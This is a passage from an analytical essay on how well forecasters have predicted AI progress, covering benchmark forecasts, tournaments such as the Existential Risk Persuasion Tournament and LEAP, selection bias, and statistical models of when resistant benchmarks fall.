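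Even the 2030 question could resolve no. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem it has recognised as solved, and the same delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof to 2034. A separate clause requires five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI, but this seems less likely to cause trouble.

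### Strict wording or a trusted judge?

Strict wording lets people forecast an event without also forecasting how someone will interpret it, and it stops people from changing the criteria once they know the result. Christiano preferred "built before the IMO" partly because he would not have to judge whether a system announced months later had trained on the answers.

Terence Tao's comments on the 2025 results, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, support fixing the conditions in advance. Tao imagined a team leader who gives students days instead of hours, rewrites the problems for them, submits only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraws a team that fails. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. He declined to comment on results from any company that had not disclosed its methods beforehand.

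But strict rules fail when something happens that their author did not foresee. In his side forecast about the hardest problem, Christiano used a fixed rule to pick that problem by its position and subject, although he would have preferred to choose it after seeing the exam. A commenter on his post warned that the rule might pick a problem that is hard for people but trivial for machines, like one from 2005 that a suitable program could prove in one line. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said he would accept the loss of credit, though he would regard it as a bit of a technicality.

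Resolution criteria strict enough to prevent every false yes would also produce false noes. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* gave companies a month to report a result, which was long enough to publish but short enough to limit accidental training on the solutions. Critics pointed out that a developer could still adjust the system after seeing the problems. Requiring the system to be open source would let outsiders check for this but exclude every private model. The market's creator knew of no rule that would stop such cheating and still count a genuine result from DeepMind, and accepted some risk of a false yes.

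A trusted judge can weigh such things case by case, but then traders have to predict how the judge will rule. The main Olympiad market would resolve yes if either bettor acknowledged a success. A trader on Manifold thought this biased the market towards yes, and feared that in December 2025 a company would announce gold with a model that had supposedly not trained on the problems. If each bettor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting such a claim, the chance that at least one would accept it was 19%. Yudkowsky also stood to gain from a yes. When a trader asked him how he would rule, he appears to have replied on Manifold only that he expected the two bettors to figure it out and hopefully write it up.

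Christiano was the judge, and his ruling is easy to trust because he conceded against his own forecast. He had also published his reading of the rules before anyone knew the result. Combining strict clauses with a judge who has explained the question's purpose in advance seems better than using either alone, because the clauses can handle the cases people foresee and the judge can handle the rest.

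### Rules for drafting a question

Most of these disputes were avoidable. The following rules would have prevented them or made them easier to settle:

1. Give separate deadlines for finishing the system, making the attempt and reporting the result. Say which year's problems count.
2. Say whether "AI" means the model alone or also the prompts and software around it, and whether people may add hints or change anything after seeing the test.
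3. State how many attempts and submissions are allowed, who grades them, and whether partial credit counts.
4. Say whether formal proofs are acceptable, and what a human translator may not give away.
5. Put cost limits and permitted tools in the question itself, not in a comment, with a method for estimating the cost of a model that has no public price.
6. Ask about the capability and the prize separately. For the Millennium problems, one question could cover a proof that independent experts have confirmed, and another the Clay Institute's recognition.
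7. Treat an open-source requirement as a separate question too, unless openness is what the forecast is about.
8. Write one sentence on what the question is meant to measure, and name a judge with no stake in the answer and a substitute in case the judge doesn't respond.
9. When the question closes, record the date of the achievement alongside the official answer, so that later readers can score the forecast both ways.

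## Which forecasters came closest?

Most of the forecasts described so far came from different people answering different questions at different times, so they can't show which kind of forecaster predicts AI best. The closest to a fair comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind LEAP, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Both groups forecast the same questions, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much.

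By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results, including one on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
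| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The Olympiad percentages come from forecasts of the year an AI would first win gold, so they are presumably the chance of a win by 2025. For the three benchmarks, participants forecast the best score in 2024, so the percentages are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

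The institute's figure of 21.4% for MATH is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Steinhardt reported that the specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The best score by the end of that year was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The specialists' forecasts would therefore give such a high score only about a 5% chance. The institute may have used an earlier date in 2024, when the record was lower, or it may have averaged the individual probabilities, which lets a few people with very high forecasts raise the figure.

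### How much better were the specialists?

Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the specialists and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. By this measure the specialists did about 65 times better, and someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now give the specialists' forecasts almost all the weight.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the four results were independent, since better language models would improve all four. If both groups thought any progress fast enough to win Olympiad gold would also bring the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of gold alone. The specialists gave gold an 8.6% chance and the other group gave it 2.3%, so the specialists' advantage would be 3.7 to 1. The right figure is probably between 3.7 and 65, but nobody asked the participants how likely all four results were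 together.

The benchmark percentages also favour high forecasts. Someone certain that MATH would reach 100% would have given a 100% chance to a score "at least as high" as the actual one, while someone whose median matched the result exactly would have given only about 50%. So the first three rows of the table show that the superforecasters expected less progress, but not how accurate either group was. The Olympiad row doesn't have this problem, since an AI either won gold by 2025 or didn't.

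On that question the specialists gave about the same probability as Christiano, who had said 8% in February 2022, and half of Yudkowsky's. Forecasters on Metaculus, which anyone can join, may have been more optimistic than any of them. Their median in July 2022 was 2029, which implies about a 21% chance by July 2025 if they thought the first win was equally likely in each of the seven years to 2029. But they may well have thought the early years less likely, and their question also required the AI to be open-source.

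### All 38 questions

The specialists' advantage disappears over the full set of questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. The average member of the public did about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

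The climate questions suggest that specialists may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect faster technological progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists were further off.

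Specialists may expect more progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts look accurate when the field moves fast. The comparison between AI and climate specialists is limited evidence for this, because they were different people and there were only two climate questions. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same tendency in LEAP. Experts and superforecasters there usually give similar forecasts about AI, and when they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress.

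Individual participants in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is less damning than it sounds because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a prediction of no change is hard to beat on those.

On MATH, both rules' predictions would have depended heavily on the date they were made. On 29 June 2022, when the published record was still 6.9%, both would have predicted about 7% for 2024. A day later, after Minerva, "no change" would have predicted 50.3%. The previous year's trend, about 43 points a year, would have reached 100% in 14 months. That trend, capped at 100%, would have come within about five points of the record at the end of 2024, but only because the jump had already happened.

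"No change" also did badly in the open survey that Epoch AI analysed, where people forecast scores for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
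| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the actual result than the existing record was on all five benchmarks, even where o3 had just raised the record. It was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. When scores are rising this quickly, people can easily beat the rule of predicting that the record won't change.

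Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The tournament participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose five people forecast 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90 for a score that turns out to be 50. They miss by 19 points on average, while their median misses by only 5. If the score turns out to be 90, they miss by 37 on average and their median misses by 35, so taking the median hardly helps. A sudden jump in scores is like the second case, because nearly every forecast is too low.

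Discussion doesn't necessarily correct such a shared error. The specialists and the superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost $100–180 million. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra called this a massive underestimate and expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details found that the specialists had started much higher than the superforecasters and, after the two groups talked, lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs.

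The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does say so, the result would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, more than any single result so far, while if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

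### Steinhardt's ranking

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He put the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the tournament's specialists, then its superforecasters, then the Hypermind crowd.

Steinhardt could compare three of the five forecasters directly because they had all forecast the scores for June 2023. Metaculus had expected slightly faster progress than he had. His own forecast was somewhat too low on MMLU and only slightly too high on MATH, so he judged that Metaculus did a little better. Hypermind's question stayed open a month longer, and its forecasters could read the numbers he had published, but the MMLU result of 86.4% still fell far outside their distribution. Their median was 72.5% in July 2022, when he objected that combining Minerva's and Chinchilla's methods should already give about 74%.

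Hypermind came last because of one benchmark. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than he had, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no results with which to score its two groups. He used Metaculus's forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the 2024 results. According to Metaculus, scores above the groups' 95th percentiles were much more likely than 5%:

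| Chance of a score above the group's 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Specialists | 15% | 30% |

This was a sensible shortcut, since Metaculus had an extra year of information. But it meant that the Metaculus forecasts, which ranked first, were also the standard for judging the groups below them. The tournament's results later showed that the superforecasters had expected too little progress on both benchmarks, as he had concluded.

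The specialists may have done better than the superforecasters partly because they heard about Minerva before their forecasts were due. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to predict Minerva, though some may have run out of time. By the later stage, at least one participant cited Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results as a reason to expect faster progress.

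Practice probably mattered too. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the specialists', but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the higher figure to having practised calibration more, because most beginners make their ranges too narrow.

Steinhardt acknowledged that he was judging from only two benchmarks, and he was one of the forecasters he ranked. Metaculus's larger record on AI is decent but not outstanding. On 64 yes-or-no questions, its crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A second Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records, scored 0.182.

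Later accounts sometimes merge Steinhardt's two years of results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites him for the finding that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, and that results fell far out in the tails of their distributions. The results in the tails were from the first year's forecasts on Hypermind. He thought the specialists did "pretty well" in the second year.

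The tournament's specialists may also have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI milestones in 2016 and again in mid-2022. Cotra found the first survey reasonably well calibrated, although progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language. The second survey was less accurate. Its respondents expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, but models did so within months.

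### Results from LEAP

LEAP puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it should eventually give a better comparison than the tournament, but few of its questions have resolved so far.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 forecast was already too low and the 2030 forecast had come true about five years early.

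The percentages make the jump look larger than it was because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. Each of the four leading models had previously solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than that combined total. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so they missed by three.

A later question was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The evaluator METR put this at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had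 reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's new figure, with almost eight months of the year left.

Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this benchmark. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. On the Millennium problems, the two groups gave almost the same probability for 2030, so AI's success there is little evidence that either group forecast better.

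Who makes a forecast may matter more than which group they belong to. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate individuals as more questions resolve.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from a wider range of people over 18 months. Todd, who had written in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six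 months" as six to 18 months.

Company leaders know about unreleased models, so they may well be better informed than everyone else. But they also have products to sell and rarely give probabilities, so their forecasts are hard to score alongside those of people who do. Hassabis's forecast about a Millennium problem, for example, was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company.

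## Do forecasters systematically underpredict sudden jumps?

Most of the forecasts described so far were too low, but most of these cases are well known because a jump occurred. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions would seem too low in cases selected this way, so these cases don't show that forecasters give sudden jumps too little probability overall.

Suppose 100 resistant benchmarks each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough within the year, and a forecaster gives 10% to each. About ten will have one. The forecasts for those ten get a Brier score of 0.81 each, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, so anyone who studies only the breakthroughs will find ten bad forecasts. But the other 90 forecasts score 0.01 each, which brings the average down to 0.09, and no other single probability given to all 100 would have scored better.

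A forecaster who gave each benchmark a 2% chance of a breakthrough would look wrong in the same ten cases. The breakthroughs show that 10% was a better forecast than 2%, but finding out whether 10% was too low requires counting the benchmarks that had no breakthrough.

Selection can't explain every miss, though. When an event given a one-in-a-thousand chance happens, bad luck is a good explanation only if the forecaster made about a thousand such forecasts. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, and the result was 50.3%. The contest covered only four benchmarks, all chosen in advance, so the crowd was almost certainly overconfident about MATH.

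### Questions written before the results

Selection bias can also arise when nobody picks the cases. A question about *when* something will happen can be scored only once it has happened, so events that happen early are scored first. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found 41 such questions, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the crowd's median date, and five came before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance of happening.

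This is weaker evidence of underprediction than it looks, because it leaves out the events that hadn't happened. Dillon sorted all 41 questions by the probability the crowd had given to each event happening by then. The crowd slightly overpredicted the 11 events to which it had given at least 25%. Even with the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, it expected nearly six of them to have happened, and only four had. Comments on the question suggest that a fifth perhaps should have counted.

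Dillon also scored 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date less than a year away. The crowd expected about 17.5 of these to happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few happening was 2.5%, but Dillon considers this weak evidence because progress in AI tends to affect many questions at once.

On 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than the crowd predicted on eight and slower on eight, so the predictions did not lean in either direction. The forecasters were overconfident, though. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where about eight would be expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. In that case, and if the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

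In a later analysis covering more benchmarks, Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 questions about AI that had resolved by June 2023, out of 111 the foundation had commissioned from Metaculus. If forecasters are calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts. A statistical test detected no departure from this over all 69 questions, but the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers, and these errors partly cancelled out.

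Some of the hardware questions concerned supercomputers that people mostly use for work other than AI, so the overestimates may be weak evidence about AI. The underestimated benchmarks are more relevant. Nobody chose these questions because a jump had occurred, and Open Philanthropy found no case among the biggest misses like Minerva, where a paper published the day before the deadline upset the forecast. Still, forecasters would also underestimate scores if progress were smooth but a little faster than they expected, and the analysis doesn't separate this from underestimating jumps.

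The AI Impacts surveys used a fixed list of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored AI researchers' 2016 answers and found that six milestones were reached earlier than the median date and six later. For the 2022 survey, he found nine early and none late, but no milestone could have been late because the earliest median date, 2024, had not yet passed.

A better test is to count the milestones reached before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. If the group were calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early, but eight already had. This is evidence of real underprediction, though it comes from few separate events. Three of the nine early milestones had been reached before the survey went out, which the respondents apparently hadn't noticed, and ChatGPT reached another five within about three months.

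### The AI Digest survey

The 421 forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed did much better. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey around the end of 2024. The table compares the survey's forecasts for 2025 with the actual results, both given as gains over the records that the survey first listed.

| Benchmark | Gain expected | Actual gain | Expected as a share of actual |
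|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 points | 25.9 points | 127% |
| FrontierMath | 38 points | 38.7 points | 98% |
| RE-Bench | 0.50 | 0.53 | 94% |
| OSWorld | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| Cybench | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |

Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the low forecast on Cybench. Some people argued that the test was hard but didn't extrapolate its trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected fast progress because companies train hard for the test and scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thought these arguments were right and was puzzled that the record stopped at about 81%, since the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

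Half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines later did just as well on the survey, or very slightly better, which suggests that the group's accuracy didn't come only from always expecting rapid progress.

Timing probably helped the respondents, because OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, and it announced o3's results around the time the survey went out. Many respondents could therefore see that a new method was working. The survey shows that informed people can forecast the year after a jump quite well, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have predicted the jump itself.

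Their other forecasts were less accurate, and erred in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

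### Todd's review

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected too little. His own forecasts were also too low, although he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the AI Digest survey unless the choice of forecasters matters a great deal. Months before Todd made his forecast, the survey's median respondent had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Both groups were forecasting the same benchmark, and the survey respondents, who answered earlier, expected more progress in less time. The LEAP panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath, but the AI Digest respondents did not.

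Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated scores as if they rose by the same number of points each time, although on the curve he had in mind, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, when forecasting the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes raising this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Within weeks an Anthropic model reached about 12 hours, up from the previous record of about five, although the measurement was so noisy that the true figure could have been anywhere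 from 5 to 66 hours.

The forecasts in Todd's review that missed by the most were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The survey's date has the same weakness as Dillon's early arrivals, because so far it could only have been proved wrong by being too late, but an error of 28 years is still very large.

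Forecasts were better outside benchmarks and mathematics. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scored, three were within his interval and two greatly underpredicted progress. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. All these forecasts cover one period of rapid progress, so they are limited evidence of whether forecasters systematically underpredict it.

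### Forecasts of jumps that didn't come

*2025 in AI predictions* collected public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the record was 37.2%. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 on artificial general intelligence arriving that year. As *2025 in AI predictions* points out, people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress, so this sample is biased towards overestimates, the opposite of the bias in a list of famous breakthroughs.

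Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow can depend greatly on when one checks it, as with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. In November, after METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

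Predictions made decades earlier were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. He also expected that within those ten years a computer would write music that critics would value. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994.

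These quotations are a biased sample too, because people repeat them for being wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources and found that some are unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The 67 computer scientists in a 1972 survey were much more cautious. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

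*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often said it was 15 to 25 years away, and then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. These predictions don't concern benchmarks or the last two years before a breakthrough, but they suggest how people can be too optimistic at one time and too pessimistic at another without changing how they think. Someone who always says "20 years" is too optimistic in 1960 and too pessimistic once the event is two years off. Researchers in Rémi Coulom's field, computer Go, similarly gave "ten years" as their estimate for Go from 2007 to 2014.

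The AI Impacts surveys show a milder form of this habit. Alexander found that the median milestone date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It would have moved six years if the researchers surveyed had always predicted that milestones were the same number of years away.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases, except forecasts that can't be scored yet. "Chance given" is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, or to a score at least as high as the actual one. Some figures are inferred from a median or an interval, and a dash means there wasn't enough information to give a figure.

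| Forecast made | Forecast | Window | Outcome | Chance given | Main cause of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2014 | Coulom: Go without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | 19 months | AlphaGo beat Fan Hui | About 10% | Method |
| Dec 2015 | Metaculus: AI beats a Go professional in 2016 | 3 months | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 20% | Method |
| Mar 2016 | Good Judgment Open: AlphaGo beats Lee | 1 week | Won 4–1 | 65% | Method |
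| Dec 2018 | AlQuraishi: protein score of 85 by 2022, or about 72 in 2020 | 2 years | 87 in 2020 | – | Method |
| Sep 2021 | Hypermind: MATH, 12.7% | 9 months | 50.3% | Under 5% | Method |
| Sep 2021 | Hypermind: MMLU, 57.1% | 9 months | 67.5% | Under 5% | Mostly scale |
| Sep 2021 | Hypermind: video, 73.0% | 9 months | 75.3% | 5–50% | Unclear |
| Sep 2021 | Hypermind: robustness, 70.4% | 9 months | 66.6% | 50–95% | No jump |
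| Feb 2022 | Christiano and Yudkowsky: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 3½ years | Gold in July 2025 | 8% and 16% | Unclear |
| Mid-2022 | Steinhardt: MATH in June 2023 | 1 year | 69.6% | 59% | Mixed |
| Mid-2022 | Steinhardt: MMLU in June 2023 | 1 year | 86.4% | 34% | Probably scale |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2024 | 2 years | All above their medians | 7–20% | Mixed |
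| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 3 years | Gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | Unclear |
| June 2024 | Chollet: "pretty skeptical" of 80% on ARC within a year | 6 months | o3 scored 87.5% | – | Method |
| Nov 2024 | Metaculus: AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 8 months | Not solved | 1% | No jump |
| Late 2024 | McLau: an OpenAI model solves one in 2025 | 1 year | Not solved | 60% | No jump |
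| Dec 2024 | Manifold: 85% on ARC under prize rules by end of 2025 | 1 year | o3 passed 85%, but outside the rules | 49% | Method |
| About end of 2024 | AI Digest: five benchmark scores | 1 year | Four above the median, one below | – | Mixed |
| Spring 2025 | Manifold: 50% on ARC-AGI-2 under prize rules in 2025 | 9 months | 24% | About 50% | No jump |
| July 2025 | Manifold: Olympiad gold | Days | Gold | 40% | Unclear |
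| Aug–Sep 2025 | LEAP experts: 20% for a Millennium problem by 2030 | 1 year | Navier–Stokes, Sept 2026 | About 4% by then | Unclear |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro, 14% in 2026 | Weeks | At least 33% | Under 50% | Unclear |
| Dec 2025 | ARC Prize: ARC-AGI-3 "will require new ideas" | 9 months | 62.7%, or 99.9% with reasoning preserved | – | Unclear |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra: AI solves the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | 6 months | Solved | 80% | Unclear |
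| Early 2026 | Metaculus: AI solves two or more FrontierMath open problems by May | Months | One or none | 37% | No jump |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters: another Millennium problem by year's end | Weeks | Riemann hypothesis | 10% | Unclear |
| Nov 2026 | Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis proved in 2035 | Days | Proved in Nov 2026 | Under 1% | Unclear |

The MATH and MMLU forecasts suggest that forecasters were worse at predicting method-driven jumps than scale-driven gains. On MATH, the Hypermind crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points and the actual gain was 43.4, so it foresaw only 13% of the gain. On MMLU, it expected the best model to beat GPT-3's score by 13.2 points and the actual gain was 23.6, so it foresaw 56%. But AlQuraishi's forecast implied 14 of the 29 points that AlphaFold 2 gained on the hardest proteins, or 48%, which is close to the MMLU figure even though AlphaFold 2 was plainly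 a new method. The MMLU result, like the MATH result, also fell outside the crowd's 90% interval.

Forecasters missed one method-driven jump by far more than any other result in the table, and they missed the others by about as much as they missed MMLU. The table can't support a stronger comparison because MMLU is the only benchmark where scale was clearly the main cause.

Some evidence from outside the table suggests that methods are harder to predict. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each modeled when AI would become transformative, using forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, both came close on spending and on computing power per dollar. But they "got killed on algorithmic progress", according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, because algorithms improved by 200% a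 year, far faster than Cotra and Davidson had assumed. The two models are related, but they separate method from scale more cleanly than any benchmark score does.

The table has 27 rows but far fewer independent events. Five rows are marked "no jump", and one, about video recognition, records progress close to the forecast. The other 21 trace back to about five developments: AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, the language models of 2021–23, the reasoning models of 2024–25 and the systems of 2026. If the 2026 systems are mainly better reasoning models, there are only four. Forecasters with no bias would be too low on all five about once in 32 times. These five are also in the table because they were surprising, and a fair sample would have many more "no jump" rows.

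### What a proper test would need

A test of whether forecasters systematically underpredict jumps would need a long list of benchmarks that had resisted progress, a numerical definition of a jump, and full probability distributions collected before any results came in. The list would have to keep benchmarks whose scores stayed flat, including those that researchers lost interest in. Dillon noticed that scores sometimes fell short of forecasts because nobody seemed to have tried, so the test should also record whether anyone made a serious attempt. It could then calculate the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, as Open Philanthropy did, and compare the results for jumps and ordinary gains.

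The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose 10% of benchmarks fall each year and forecasters say 5%, which would be a serious bias. Among 100 independent benchmarks, the forecasters would expect five to fall in a year. If they were right, ten or more would fall only about 3% of the time, so ten would be decent evidence against them. But at the true rate of 10%, fewer than ten would fall about 45% of the time, and a test that required ten would miss the bias. With 200 benchmarks, a similarly strict test would detect it about 80% of the time.

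But benchmarks aren't independent. If the correlation between any two of them falling in the same year is *r*, then *n* benchmarks carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 50 benchmarks and a correlation of only 0.1, that is equivalent to about 8.5 independent benchmarks a year, so reaching 200 would take about 24 years. A test could finish sooner only if it used fields where one new AI model doesn't raise all the scores together.

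## Can a statistical model say when a resistant benchmark will fall?

A statistical model can use how long a benchmark has resisted to estimate the probability that it will fall soon. A benchmark falls when a system reaches an agreed score, such as 85% on the ARC puzzles. The formulas are short, but choosing the numbers to put into them is hard, and some reasonable choices failed badly in 2026.

### A constant chance per year

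The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance per unit of time that a benchmark will fall if it hasn't already. The probability that the benchmark survives for *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). If *h* is 0.2 a year, the benchmark has an 82% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving five.

This model is memoryless, so a benchmark that has stood for twenty years is as likely to fall next year as a new one. That suits radioactive atoms, whose decay rates physicists have measured. But nobody knows a benchmark's hazard rate in advance, and the years it has already survived are evidence about that rate.

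### Learning the rate from survival

The usual way to represent an unknown hazard is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Roughly speaking, the forecaster reasons as if they had already seen *a* falls in *b* years of watching similar benchmarks. If this one then stands for *T* years, *b* grows to *b* + *T* while *a* stays the same. Averaging e^(−*hs*) over all the possible hazards gives

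P(survives *s* more years) = ((*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *s*))^*a*

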